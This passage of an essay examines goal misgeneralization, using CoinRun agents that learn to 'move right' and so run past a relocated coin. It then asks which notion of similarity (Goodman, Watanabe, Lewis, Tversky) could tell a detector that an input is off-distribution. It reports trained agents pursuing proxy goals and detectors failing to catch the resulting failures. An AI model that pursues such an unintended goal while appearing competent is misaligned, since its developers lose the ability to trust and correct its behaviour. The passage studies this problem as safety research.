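# Which notion of similarity should decide whether a model is off-distribution

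## The question: when will a learned goal carry over to a new situation?

Out-of-distribution generalization is how a machine learning model behaves in situations unlike the ones it learned from. Every model learns from a limited sample of situations, and people then use it in others. There, a model that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing agent, can fail by losing its skill, or by keeping its skill and applying it to something its designers never wanted. The usual example of the second failure is an agent that plays a simple video game called CoinRun.

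*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that earned more of it. A CoinRun character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and moving monsters in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin brings the only reward, and a level ends when the character takes the coin, dies, or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so new levels are practically unlimited. The designers wanted to measure how well skill transfers to new levels. Agents that practised on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000.

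In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end, then placed the coin at random reachable spots. The agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. To find out what it was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall", and much better than "get the coin".

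A model's training distribution is the probability of each situation appearing in its training. Here, levels with the coin anywhere but the right-hand end had probability zero. The designers' intended goal was getting the coin. Moving right was a proxy goal, a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. The model then showed goal misgeneralization, keeping its skills in a new situation but using them for a goal its designers did not intend. The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes this case from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain the difference.

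Small changes to the training distribution can have a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

### Failures of skill and failures of goal

CoinRun agents can also fail in the ordinary way, by losing the ability to play. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on one level until it took the coin every time, then changed only the style of the background. Its success rate fell to 34.6%. The coin had not moved, so the goals of moving right and getting the coin still required the same behavior.

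Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it followed the new partner and collected penalties that it could observe. Its competence made the result worse, since an agent that does nothing in that world scores about zero.

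Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal test. Take the path an agent follows in the new environment and work out how probable that path is under two hypotheses. On the "agent" hypothesis something is steering towards a reward. Nobody knows which reward, so the calculation averages over the candidates R:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R)

Under the "device" hypothesis, a fixed rule produces the path by turning observations into actions without aiming at anything, and the calculation averages over such rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and the agent hypothesis, on average, makes the paths more probable than the device hypothesis does. The researchers tried the test on scripted paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position,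 and 0.07 to a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting square.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything larger than a grid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition makes goal-directedness precise but leaves "low reward" to judgement. This matters for CoinRun, where an agent that isn't pursuing the coin still often runs into it.

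Shah and colleagues gave a broader definition that applies to any learning system. A model has a capability if a little tuning is enough to make it do the corresponding task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. If the model lacks those capabilities, the failure counts as one of capability instead. The definition doesn't require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to reach it.

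The extra condition is hard to apply. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried several detectors on a CoinRun agent, and they suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Whether such an agent is "capable" of getting the coin depends on how much tuning still counts as "a little". Shah and colleagues do include CoinRun among their cases, and most later work has followed them.

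### Kinds of shift, and how a detector works

Machine learning has older terms for the mismatch between training and use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y | X), the distribution of right answers for a given input, stays the same. For example, a dog in a raincoat may look unlike the dogs in the training data, but the right answer is still "dog". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists new weather, lighting or sensors as everyday causes. In semantic shift, also called concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, typically because a new category has appeared, as when someone shows a fox to a model trained only on cats and dogs.

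By these definitions, the moved coin is a covariate shift, because the pictures are new but the right response to any given picture is still to go to the coin. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether models generalize, and build their detectors to catch semantic shift. Those detectors are therefore not designed to catch a case like the moved coin. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes the view that a model should cope with every covariate shift. It argues that some shifted inputs lie outside what a model can reliably handle, and that a detector should reject them even when the model gives the right answer, because that answer may be a coincidence. The moved coin supports this position, since the model failed to generalize to it.

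A detector gives each input a number, the detection score, and flags the input when the number crosses a threshold. One popular score is the probability a classifier gives to its most likely label, and an input is suspect when that probability is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this score as competitive. Moving the threshold to miss fewer off-distribution inputs causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random off-distribution case as more unusual than a random training case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

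*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a detector of altered scenes on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The dataset had 500 ordinary starting scenes and 1,400 altered ones, with changes to such things as the lighting, the camera or the layout of objects. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.945. At the chosen threshold, it flagged about 85% of the altered scenes and 6% of the ordinary ones. It caught every camera change but only 61% of layout changes, even though it had been trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of change, which most detectors don't have.

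### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A high AUROC shows only that a detector is good at separating inputs that come from the training data's source from inputs that don't. Whether an input comes from a different source is the source question. An engineer usually cares about the performance question, which is whether the model will perform badly on the input. Someone worried about misgeneralization needs to answer the goal question, which is whether the goal the model learned will still match the intended one in the new situation.

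*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the source question from the performance question. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and calls everything else out-of-model-scope. Many inputs from another source are within scope, and many familiar-looking inputs are outside it, because models also make errors on data just like their training data. Another weakness of the source question is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, and no step was obviously the one at which the photographs became off-distribution.

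In the robot experiment, 751 of the 1,400 runs that began from altered scenes succeeded and 649 failed. A detector that answered the source question perfectly would have flagged all 1,400, and more than half of those flags would have been false alarms about failure. To predict failure, Zhu and colleagues needed a separate model that monitored the arm's movements, and its AUROC was 0.850 after 60 actions.

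Neither question mentions goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the goal question an exact form. Given an intended goal and a proxy goal, a level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, and distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end is non-distinguishing. So, presumably, is a level where the coin has moved to a passage that the agent must use to go right. The dangerous change is from training mostly on non-distinguishing levels to use mostly on distinguishing ones. The training distribution can still include a few distinguishing levels that are too rare to correct the agent. On those levels, the answer to the source question is "same source"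 even though the goals diverge.

Performance can also mislead, because an agent can do well on a level by accident while aiming at the wrong thing. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that chose at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The researchers attributed the small difference to the agent's skill with monsters and lava, and they watched it jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but this problem can arise under either method.

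Conversely, a new source can do no harm. In a replication in an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one during training.

| CoinRun case | Different source? | Poor performance? | Do the learned and intended goals still agree? |
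|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh level, coin at the right-hand end | No | No | Yes |
| New background, coin at the right-hand end (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin moved, agent runs past it (Langosco and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coin moved, agent hits it by luck (Armstrong and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Coin moved, agent trained on scattered coins (Shah and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |

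Four of the five cases get the same answer to the source question, but they cover every combination of answers to the other two questions. A detector that answered the source question perfectly would therefore flag a change of wallpaper just as it would flag a moved coin.

Looking inside the model does not by itself solve the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a newer sense, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model's prediction relies on. That check is sensible for a system that lands aircraft, but CoinRun levels with a moved coin would probably pass it, because the agent relies on floors, gaps and monsters, which are all still there.

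### Five candidate measures

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) use the term "goal generalisation" for the wider problem of predicting what an agent will pursue in a new situation, given what it was trained on. Any such prediction depends on judging that the new situation resembles the old ones in some respect. The candidate notions of similarity differ in which respect they use.

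Input-space similarity is closeness of the raw data, such as pixels or text. By this measure, a CoinRun level barely changes when its coin is moved a few steps from its usual place. Representation-space similarity is closeness of the activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each input. Learner-relative similarity is how much training on one case changes the model's behaviour on another. Task-relative similarity is closeness in the features that bear on a stated goal or reward, which in CoinRun include the coin's position but not the wallpaper. The last candidate is agreement among the goals that fit the training data. One collects several such goals and checks whether they recommend the same behaviour in the new situation, which doesn't require a distance measure.

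## Why similarity settles nothing until the respects are named

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that questions of overall similarity have no answer. If he is right, we can't avoid choosing among these measures by asking whether a new situation is similar overall to the ones in training. Six of his strictures, or criticisms, concern particular uses philosophers had made of similarity, such as explaining what makes a picture realistic, and the seventh concerns similarity itself.

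### Goodman's argument

Any two things have at least one property in common. A violin and a glacier, for example, both weigh more than a feather. If sharing one property were enough to make two things similar, everything would be similar to everything else, and calling two things similar would convey nothing. Requiring them to share every property would mean that no two things are similar.

Goodman argues that counting shared properties cannot show that a and b are more alike than c and d. He treats a property as the class of things that have it, so being red is just belonging to the class of red things. Since any collection of things makes a class, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. In an infinite universe all these numbers are infinite, and he counts them as equal too.

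Goodman argues that the importance of a shared property shifts with context and interest, so weighting properties by importance doesn't settle which things are similar, though he agrees that it is closer to what people do. At an airport check-in desk, for example, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where the bags are going and who owns them.

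His other example involves a glass of water, a glass of hydrochloric acid, and a glass of water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the red glass is more like the glass of water. A detector that compared photographs of the glasses pixel by pixel would pair the water with the acid.

Goodman compares similarity with motion. Things move only relative to a frame of reference, and they are similar only in some respect. Physicists still talk about motion, because naming the frame completes the statement. But naming the respect makes the word "similar" redundant, since "these bags are similar in being heavy" means only that both bags are heavy. Goodman wrote that "is similar to" amounts to "little more than a blank to be filled".

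The problem remains even when we compare things by one simple quality, such as pitch. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave above. Both answers are legitimate. Pitch depends on frequency, and the D is closer in frequency, but a musician has good reason to choose the other C.

Goodman's sixth stricture also implies that every two members of a group can be similar without the whole group having anything in common. For example, one disc might be half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. In the same way, a new case may closely resemble one training case, which resembles another, but lack the feature that made the model's behaviour appropriate in the rest of the training set.

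### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe published the ugly duckling theorem in 1969. According to the theorem, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans if every way of describing them counts equally.

A predicate is anything that is either true or false of an object, and two predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one. A predicate on n objects is therefore a choice of yes or no for each object, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. If a predicate is true of two objects, x and y, the answers for both must be yes, and the answers for the other n − 2 objects are free. So 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of both, whichever two objects x and y are. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of x alone, 2ⁿ⁻² of y alone, and 2ⁿ⁻² of neither. Any two objects therefore have the same answer for exactly half of all predicates.

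Three objects allow only eight predicates. Suppose level A is an ordinary CoinRun training level, B is A with a new background, and C is A with the coin moved away from the right-hand end.

| Predicate | A (training level) | B (new background) | C (moved coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no coin | No | No | No |
| Has neither change | Yes | No | No |
| Has the new background | No | Yes | No |
| Has a moved coin | No | No | Yes |
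| Has the coin at the right-hand end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the old background | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has exactly one change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a coin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A and B share two predicates, "has the coin at the right-hand end" and "contains a coin". A and C share "has the old background" and "contains a coin". B and C share "has exactly one change" and "contains a coin". Every pair shares two predicates, which matches the formula 2³⁻² = 2.

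The count gives no reason to strike out "has exactly one change", though most people will want to because it seems contrived, and removing it would make B and C less alike than the other pairs. The predicate looks contrived because the table describes levels by coin and background, but we could just as well start with other features. If we describe each level by the position of its coin and whether its number of changes is odd or even, A and C differ on both features, while A and B differ on only one, so the moved coin is further from training than the new background. If we instead use background and whether the number of changes is odd or even, the new background is further from training than the moved coin. Any two of the three features determine the third, so both descriptions contain the same information, and the choice of basic features decides which level is more off-distribution.

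*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) lists the ways to avoid the absurd conclusion that everything does. One can question the theorem's assumptions about infinity, hold that properties are sparse (only a few predicates correspond to real properties), or deny that the degree of resemblance depends on the number of shared properties.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) breaks the tie by giving predicates unequal weights. A predicate gets a larger weight if a shorter computer program can pick out the objects in question, so simple predicates count for more. A weakness of all such proposals is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the general theory, changing the language changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for predicates as short as those in the table, that amount could reverse the order. Favouring simplicity may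 also give the wrong result. A program that moves a character to the right is plausibly shorter than one that finds a coin, so the measure could treat levels as alike just where the two goals diverge.

### Grue: the same problem for prediction

Goodman had already raised the problem for prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with a riddle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes as perhaps his most famous contribution. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2101.

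Saying that future emeralds will be like past ones doesn't help us predict their color. A new emerald will resemble the old ones even if it is blue, because they will all be grue (green if examined before a certain time, and blue otherwise). Goodman makes the same point with a graph in his fifth stricture. A scientist measures two quantities several times, and the points fall on a straight line. Wherever the next point falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so it will continue some pattern. Goodman therefore accepted that the future will resemble the past in some way, but he couldn't say which.

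Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" includes a date and that of "green" does not by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word whose definition includes a date. The same switch of basic terms made "exactly one change" a basic feature. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue emeralds and ugly ducklings.

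Goodman's solution was to look at past use. People have often used "green" to predict new cases and have never used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. That makes it projectible, or fit for extending from observed cases to unobserved ones. On this view, standards of similarity come from the practice of prediction and can't justify it. Other, formal answers favour hypotheses that depend on few features.

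Entrenchment helps less with a trained model than with emeralds. "Get the coin" and "move right" are related in the same way as "green" and "grue", because both goals led to the same behaviour on every training level Langosco and colleagues used. But "move right" is as ordinary and familiar as "get the coin", so the history of human language can't rule it out the way it rules out the invented word "grue". Even if it could, a network trained from scratch on a video game has no access to that history.

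### Where the respects could come from

The philosopher W. V. Quine accepted much of this and looked for the respects in biology. In *Natural Kinds* (1969) he argued that people and animals are born with a spacing of qualities, a sense of which things are near one another. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without this spacing, all stimuli would be equally alike to it, and it could never form a habit. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says this sense works as well as it does presumably because natural selection has fitted it to the regularities of nature.

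Quine expected each science to replace the innate standards of similarity with its own, as Khalidi explains in *Naturalizing Kinds*. Colour dominates the human sense of similarity, but Quine called it "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Chemists would compare samples by their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by their ancestry or genes. Eventually, each science could stop using a general notion of similarity and count identical parts instead. For example, one organism would be closer to a second than to a third if it shared more gene variants with the second.

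Quine explains well how learning gets started, but he concedes a lot to Goodman, because he ends with a different similarity for each science. Khalidi thinks there are still natural kinds, the groupings that science discovers, because scientists can still pick out categories that support explanations and predictions. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman and holds that there are only relevant kinds, some of which people devise for a new purpose. Quine's evolutionary argument is also limited, because selection can only favour distinctions that made a difference to survival. A model's nearest equivalent to natural selection is its training, and in CoinRun, training did not reward the agent for telling the coin apart from the end of the level.

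Psychologists had a more direct interest in defending similarity, because they use it to explain memory, learning and categorization. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agree with Goodman that similarity is very flexible, but argue that it varies in an orderly way. People rate a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context is pets than when they have no context. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, 49% of participants chose Sweden as the country most like Austria when the other options were Poland and Hungary, but only 14% did when Norway replaced Poland. Poland and Hungary were communist states at the time, so including Poland made politics the natural way to group the countries, whereas including Norway made it geography.

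Expertise has a similar effect. Medin and colleagues cite research in which novices grouped physics problems by their surface features and experts grouped them by the underlying principles.

They propose that comparing things itself helps to fix the respects. To compare two things, people first have to match up their parts, which they can do in more than one way. Suppose one person wears a striped shirt and plain trousers, and another wears a plain shirt and striped trousers. Whether the stripes count as a match depends on whether we insist on comparing shirt with shirt. A feature also tends to carry more weight when it belongs to a larger system that the two things share.

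One answer to the charge that naming the respects makes "similar" redundant is that most real judgements combine many properties, unlike "these bags are similar in being heavy", which involves only one. The rule for combining the properties also affects the judgement, and there is evidence that people multiply matches and mismatches instead of adding them. A judgement based on many properties is also useful for prediction, because if two things are alike in a dozen ways, it is reasonable to expect them to be alike in another way that nobody has checked. *The role of similarity in categorization* concludes that similarity can be constrained enough to partly explain many categories.

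The psychological reply explains how people judge similarity, but it doesn't establish that their judgements suit a given purpose. A tester who has just looked at fifty changes of wallpaper will probably find a moved coin striking, while one who has just looked at fifty rearranged levels may not notice it. Whether the agent will run past the coin doesn't depend on what the tester has just seen.

The philosophers Lieven Decock and Igor Douven argue that Goodman's criticisms do not justify dismissing similarity. They point out that the counting argument assumes that a property is just a class of objects and that every class of objects is a property. Both assumptions are open to doubt. If a context can determine which classes count as properties, it can also determine how similar two things are, and they see no reason in principle why it couldn't.

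They add that exact theories of this kind already exist. One is the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which replaces a single overall distance with many separate spaces, such as one for colour and one for time. A context selects some of the spaces and can stretch their axes, so that differences along some dimensions count for more. Natural properties are the convex regions, those that contain every point between any two of their points. For example, any shade between two reds is also red.

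Decock and Douven are right that a relative notion can be precise. Similarity has a definite value once someone has chosen the spaces and the weights. But the theory takes the choice of context as given, and for someone building a detector, that choice is the hard part. The two sides disagree little on this point. Goodman denied that similarity was of any use until someone had specified the respects, and his critics specify them before they calculate anything. The convexity rule would not have helped with CoinRun either, since the region "further to the right" satisfies it as well as "near the coin" does.

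### Networks may rely on other respects

Quine, the psychologists and the theory of conceptual spaces all take their respects from human beings or human science. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a reason to doubt that neural networks share them. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Many researchers took these errors as a sign that networks had failed to learn the real features of objects. Buckner considers the possibility that the networks are detecting real patterns that people can't see.

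The main evidence is a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They made tiny changes to photographs so that a network would misclassify them, then relabelled the photographs to match the network's errors. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone. Almost every label looked wrong to a human, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The changes that made the first network see a cat must therefore have contained patterns that are correlated with cats in unaltered photographs.

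Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle by asking which of these patterns are safe to project to new cases. Some may be genuine features of the world that human senses miss. Others may be artefacts, patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument. He compares these to lens flare in a photograph. The flare isn't an object in the scene, and mistaking it for one would lead to errors, but a person who knows how it arises can use it to tell where the sun is.

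If Buckner is right, a tester can't establish that an input is close to the training data by looking at it. Two inputs can look alike to the tester but be far apart in the features the network relies on, or look different but be close together. This partly supports measuring similarity inside the model. But a model can rely on a pattern that predicts the right answer throughout training and fails elsewhere, and a measure built on the model's own features would then have the same flaw. The experiment also used image classifiers, so it doesn't show how often agents learn goals in terms of features that people don't recognize.

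### Choosing the weights by purpose: Nixon's button

A well-known philosophical precedent for choosing respects and weights to suit a purpose comes from the study of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis analysed them in terms of possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. This analysis depends on overall similarity, which Goodman had attacked three years earlier.

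Kit Fine raised an objection in a 1975 review of the book. The sentence "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true if the button was connected and working. But in some possible worlds Nixon presses the button, the mechanism fails, and life goes on much as before. Such a world seems far more similar to ours than one where a war destroys civilization, so on Lewis's account the sentence would be false.

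Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that the similarity that matters for counterfactuals differs from the kind that first comes to mind, and he ranked the respects that determine it. The most important is avoiding large and widespread violations of the laws of nature, which he called miracles. The second is maximizing the region of space and time in which the facts match the actual world perfectly. The third is avoiding small, local miracles. Approximate likeness in particular facts counts for little or nothing, however much people care about those facts. He then assumed that the actual laws are deterministic and compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

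| World | Miracles | Match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon presses the button and war follows | One small one, just before he presses it | Perfect until then, very poor afterwards |
| Nixon presses the button with no law broken | None | No perfect match at any time, because the whole past has to differ |
| Nixon presses the button and the signal dies in the wire | Two small ones | Perfect until then, approximate afterwards |
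| The signal dies and every trace of the event vanishes | Many, over a wide area | Perfect before and again afterwards |

A world that breaks no laws has no perfect match with our past, and Lewis ranks that match above avoiding one small miracle, so the war world is closer to ours. The world where the signal dies contains an extra small miracle. Its future is only roughly like ours, because Nixon remembers pressing the button and has left his fingerprint on it, and Lewis gives rough likeness almost no weight. Removing every such trace would take miracles in many places at once, which count most heavily against a world in his ranking. The war world is therefore the closest, and the sentence about Nixon is true.

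Lewis openly started from counterfactuals whose truth was not in dispute and looked for a similarity relation that would make them true. The obvious objection is that this is circular, because it uses the truth of the Nixon sentence to choose the similarity relation that was supposed to explain that truth.

The charge weakens Lewis's ranking more as an explanation than as a guide. His four priorities did more than repeat the judgments he used to choose them, because they also implied whether countless other sentences were true, and those implications could be wrong. In 2001 Adam Elga argued that some of them were. He claimed that, given the physics of heat, a single small miracle can join a very different past to exactly the actual future. If so, the ranking would not favor worlds that keep the past fixed. Lewis also could not decide whether approximate likeness should count for little or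 for nothing, because different examples supported different answers.

Someone who tunes a detector on known failures is in much the same position. Suppose we know that a CoinRun agent's goal still agrees with the intended one when the background changes, but not when the coin moves to an out-of-the-way ledge. One measure that fits both cases gives heavy weight to the coin's distance from the right-hand end. Another gives heavy weight to whether the coin lies off the route that leads right. The two measures give different answers for a coin moved to a narrow passage that every route must go through. An agent that simply moves right will collect that coin, so only the measure based on the route is correct. The original cases gave no reason to prefer it, just as the emeralds dug up so far give no reason to prefer green to grue.

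More verdicts about coins on ledges would not separate the two measures, because all of them would fit both. Only a case where the measures disagree can separate them, and someone has to find out what the agent does in that case before relying on either measure.

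## What psychology found about similarity and generalization

Psychologists have compared rival measures of similarity by finding cases where the measures give different results and asking people to judge those cases. Most started from the geometric model, which represents objects as points in a space and their dissimilarity as the distance between those points. A detector that flags an input because it lies far from the training data relies on the same geometric model.

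### Three axioms of distance

A mathematical distance obeys three axioms. Minimality means that every object is at distance zero from itself and that no distance is negative. Symmetry means that a is as far from b as b is from a. The triangle inequality means that the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) gave reasons to doubt that human similarity judgements obey any of these axioms.

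Minimality is questionable if we measure similarity by how often people mistake one thing for another, because in some recognition experiments people identified an object as a different one more often than as itself. Tversky studied symmetry in more depth. He drew up 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other, and asked 69 students in Israel which order they preferred when comparing them. For one pair, 66 of them preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. On average, they gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

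These ratings might reflect habits of speech, but Tversky and a colleague found the same asymmetry without asking anyone about similarity. They flashed two block letters on a screen, one after the other, and asked 32 people whether the letters were identical. One letter, the standard, stayed the same through a series of trials. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

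Tversky's case against the triangle inequality was an example adapted from William James. Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. He acknowledged that such examples don't strictly refute the axiom, since it concerns sums of distances and nobody had measured those distances. *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, by Decock and Douven, mentions a 1982 study by Tversky and Itamar Gati that did find violations, in experiments where the objects were similar in entirely different respects.

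### Tversky's contrast model

Tversky replaced points in a space with sets of features. In his contrast model, shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar:

similarity of a to b = θ × shared − α × only a − β × only b

Here "shared" measures how prominent the features that a and b have in common are, "only a" measures this for the features only a has, and "only b" for the features only b has. The weights are θ, α and β. Tversky suggested that people judging how similar a is to b focus on a, so a's distinctive features count for more and α is larger than β.

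Suppose a and b share 3 features, 1 feature belongs only to a, 5 belong only to b, and all features stand out equally. Let θ be 1, α be 0.8 and β be 0.2. Then the similarity of a to b is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.2, and the similarity of b to a is 3 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.2. The negative value has no special meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. The students presumably knew more about China than about North Korea, so if a is North Korea and b is China, the model gives the asymmetry they showed.

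The model also predicts ratings fairly well from features that people list themselves. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, while another 40 people listed each vehicle's characteristics. Counting shared and unshared features gave predictions that correlated 0.72 with the ratings. Taking account of how many people had mentioned each feature raised the correlation to 0.87.

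People don't treat similarity and difference as exact opposites. When Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. The students knew a lot about both Germanys, so they could think of many shared features and many unshared ones. Tversky argued that they attended more to the shared features when judging similarity and more to the unshared ones when judging difference. A rule for spotting unusual cases may therefore not be the reverse of a rule for spotting familiar ones.

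Tversky's evidence about context has held up less well. In the Austria experiment, far fewer people chose Sweden when Norway replaced Poland among the options. He proposed that a feature gains weight when it helps to sort the options into groups. Medin and colleagues had pointed out a simpler possibility, that Norway draws votes from Sweden, and Poland from Hungary, without anyone changing their mind about Austria. This could explain much of the drop. When Poland was an option, 49% chose Sweden and 51% chose Hungary or Poland. When Norway replaced it, 40% chose Sweden or Norway and 60% chose Hungary. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, context lowered Sweden's share only from 49% to 40%, and the rest of the drop came from people choosing Norway instead of Sweden.

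Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments on faces and countries in four studies with 855 people. They found a smaller shift than Tversky's, in the same direction. When they asked people to rank all the options, which stops similar options from splitting the vote, the combined effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. One of the four studies, on faces, still had a shift of 17.5 percentage points, which they could not explain. These replications don't count against the effect of naming a context, as when people compare a snake and a raccoon as pets, because that is a different kind of manipulation.

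### Gärdenfors's reply

Tversky's results are a problem for a single fixed distance, but Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces allow the weight of each dimension to change with the context. In *Human and Machine Perception*, Gärdenfors replies that the process of judging similarity explains Tversky's results better than a list of features does, because different dimensions can be prominent in different comparisons.

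The reply works for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Suppose countries differ only in geography and politics, and the distance between two countries is a weighted sum of these differences, with weights that add up to 1.

| Pair | Difference in geography | Difference in politics | Distance with equal weights | Distance with shifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica and Cuba | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 (geography only) |
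| Cuba and Russia | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 (politics only) |
| Jamaica and Russia | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 (any weights) |

With equal weights, the direct distance from Jamaica to Russia is 9 and the distance through Cuba is 10, so the triangle inequality holds. It also holds for any other fixed weights. But if people think of geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, and of politics when they compare Cuba with Russia, the distance through Cuba falls to 2 and the inequality fails. Changing weights can also produce asymmetry. Decock and Douven point out that people may think of different dimensions when they compare China with North Korea than when they compare North Korea with China.

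Decock and Douven conclude that both theories fit the known evidence on comparisons between single objects. One worry is that a theory free to choose new weights for every comparison can fit almost any judgement afterwards, and Tversky's theory has the same freedom in its choice of features. Decock and Douven note that Tversky's experiments made the relevant features obvious, as in simple drawings of faces, whereas in everyday comparisons it can be hard to tell which features matter, which was Goodman's complaint.

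### Shepard's law

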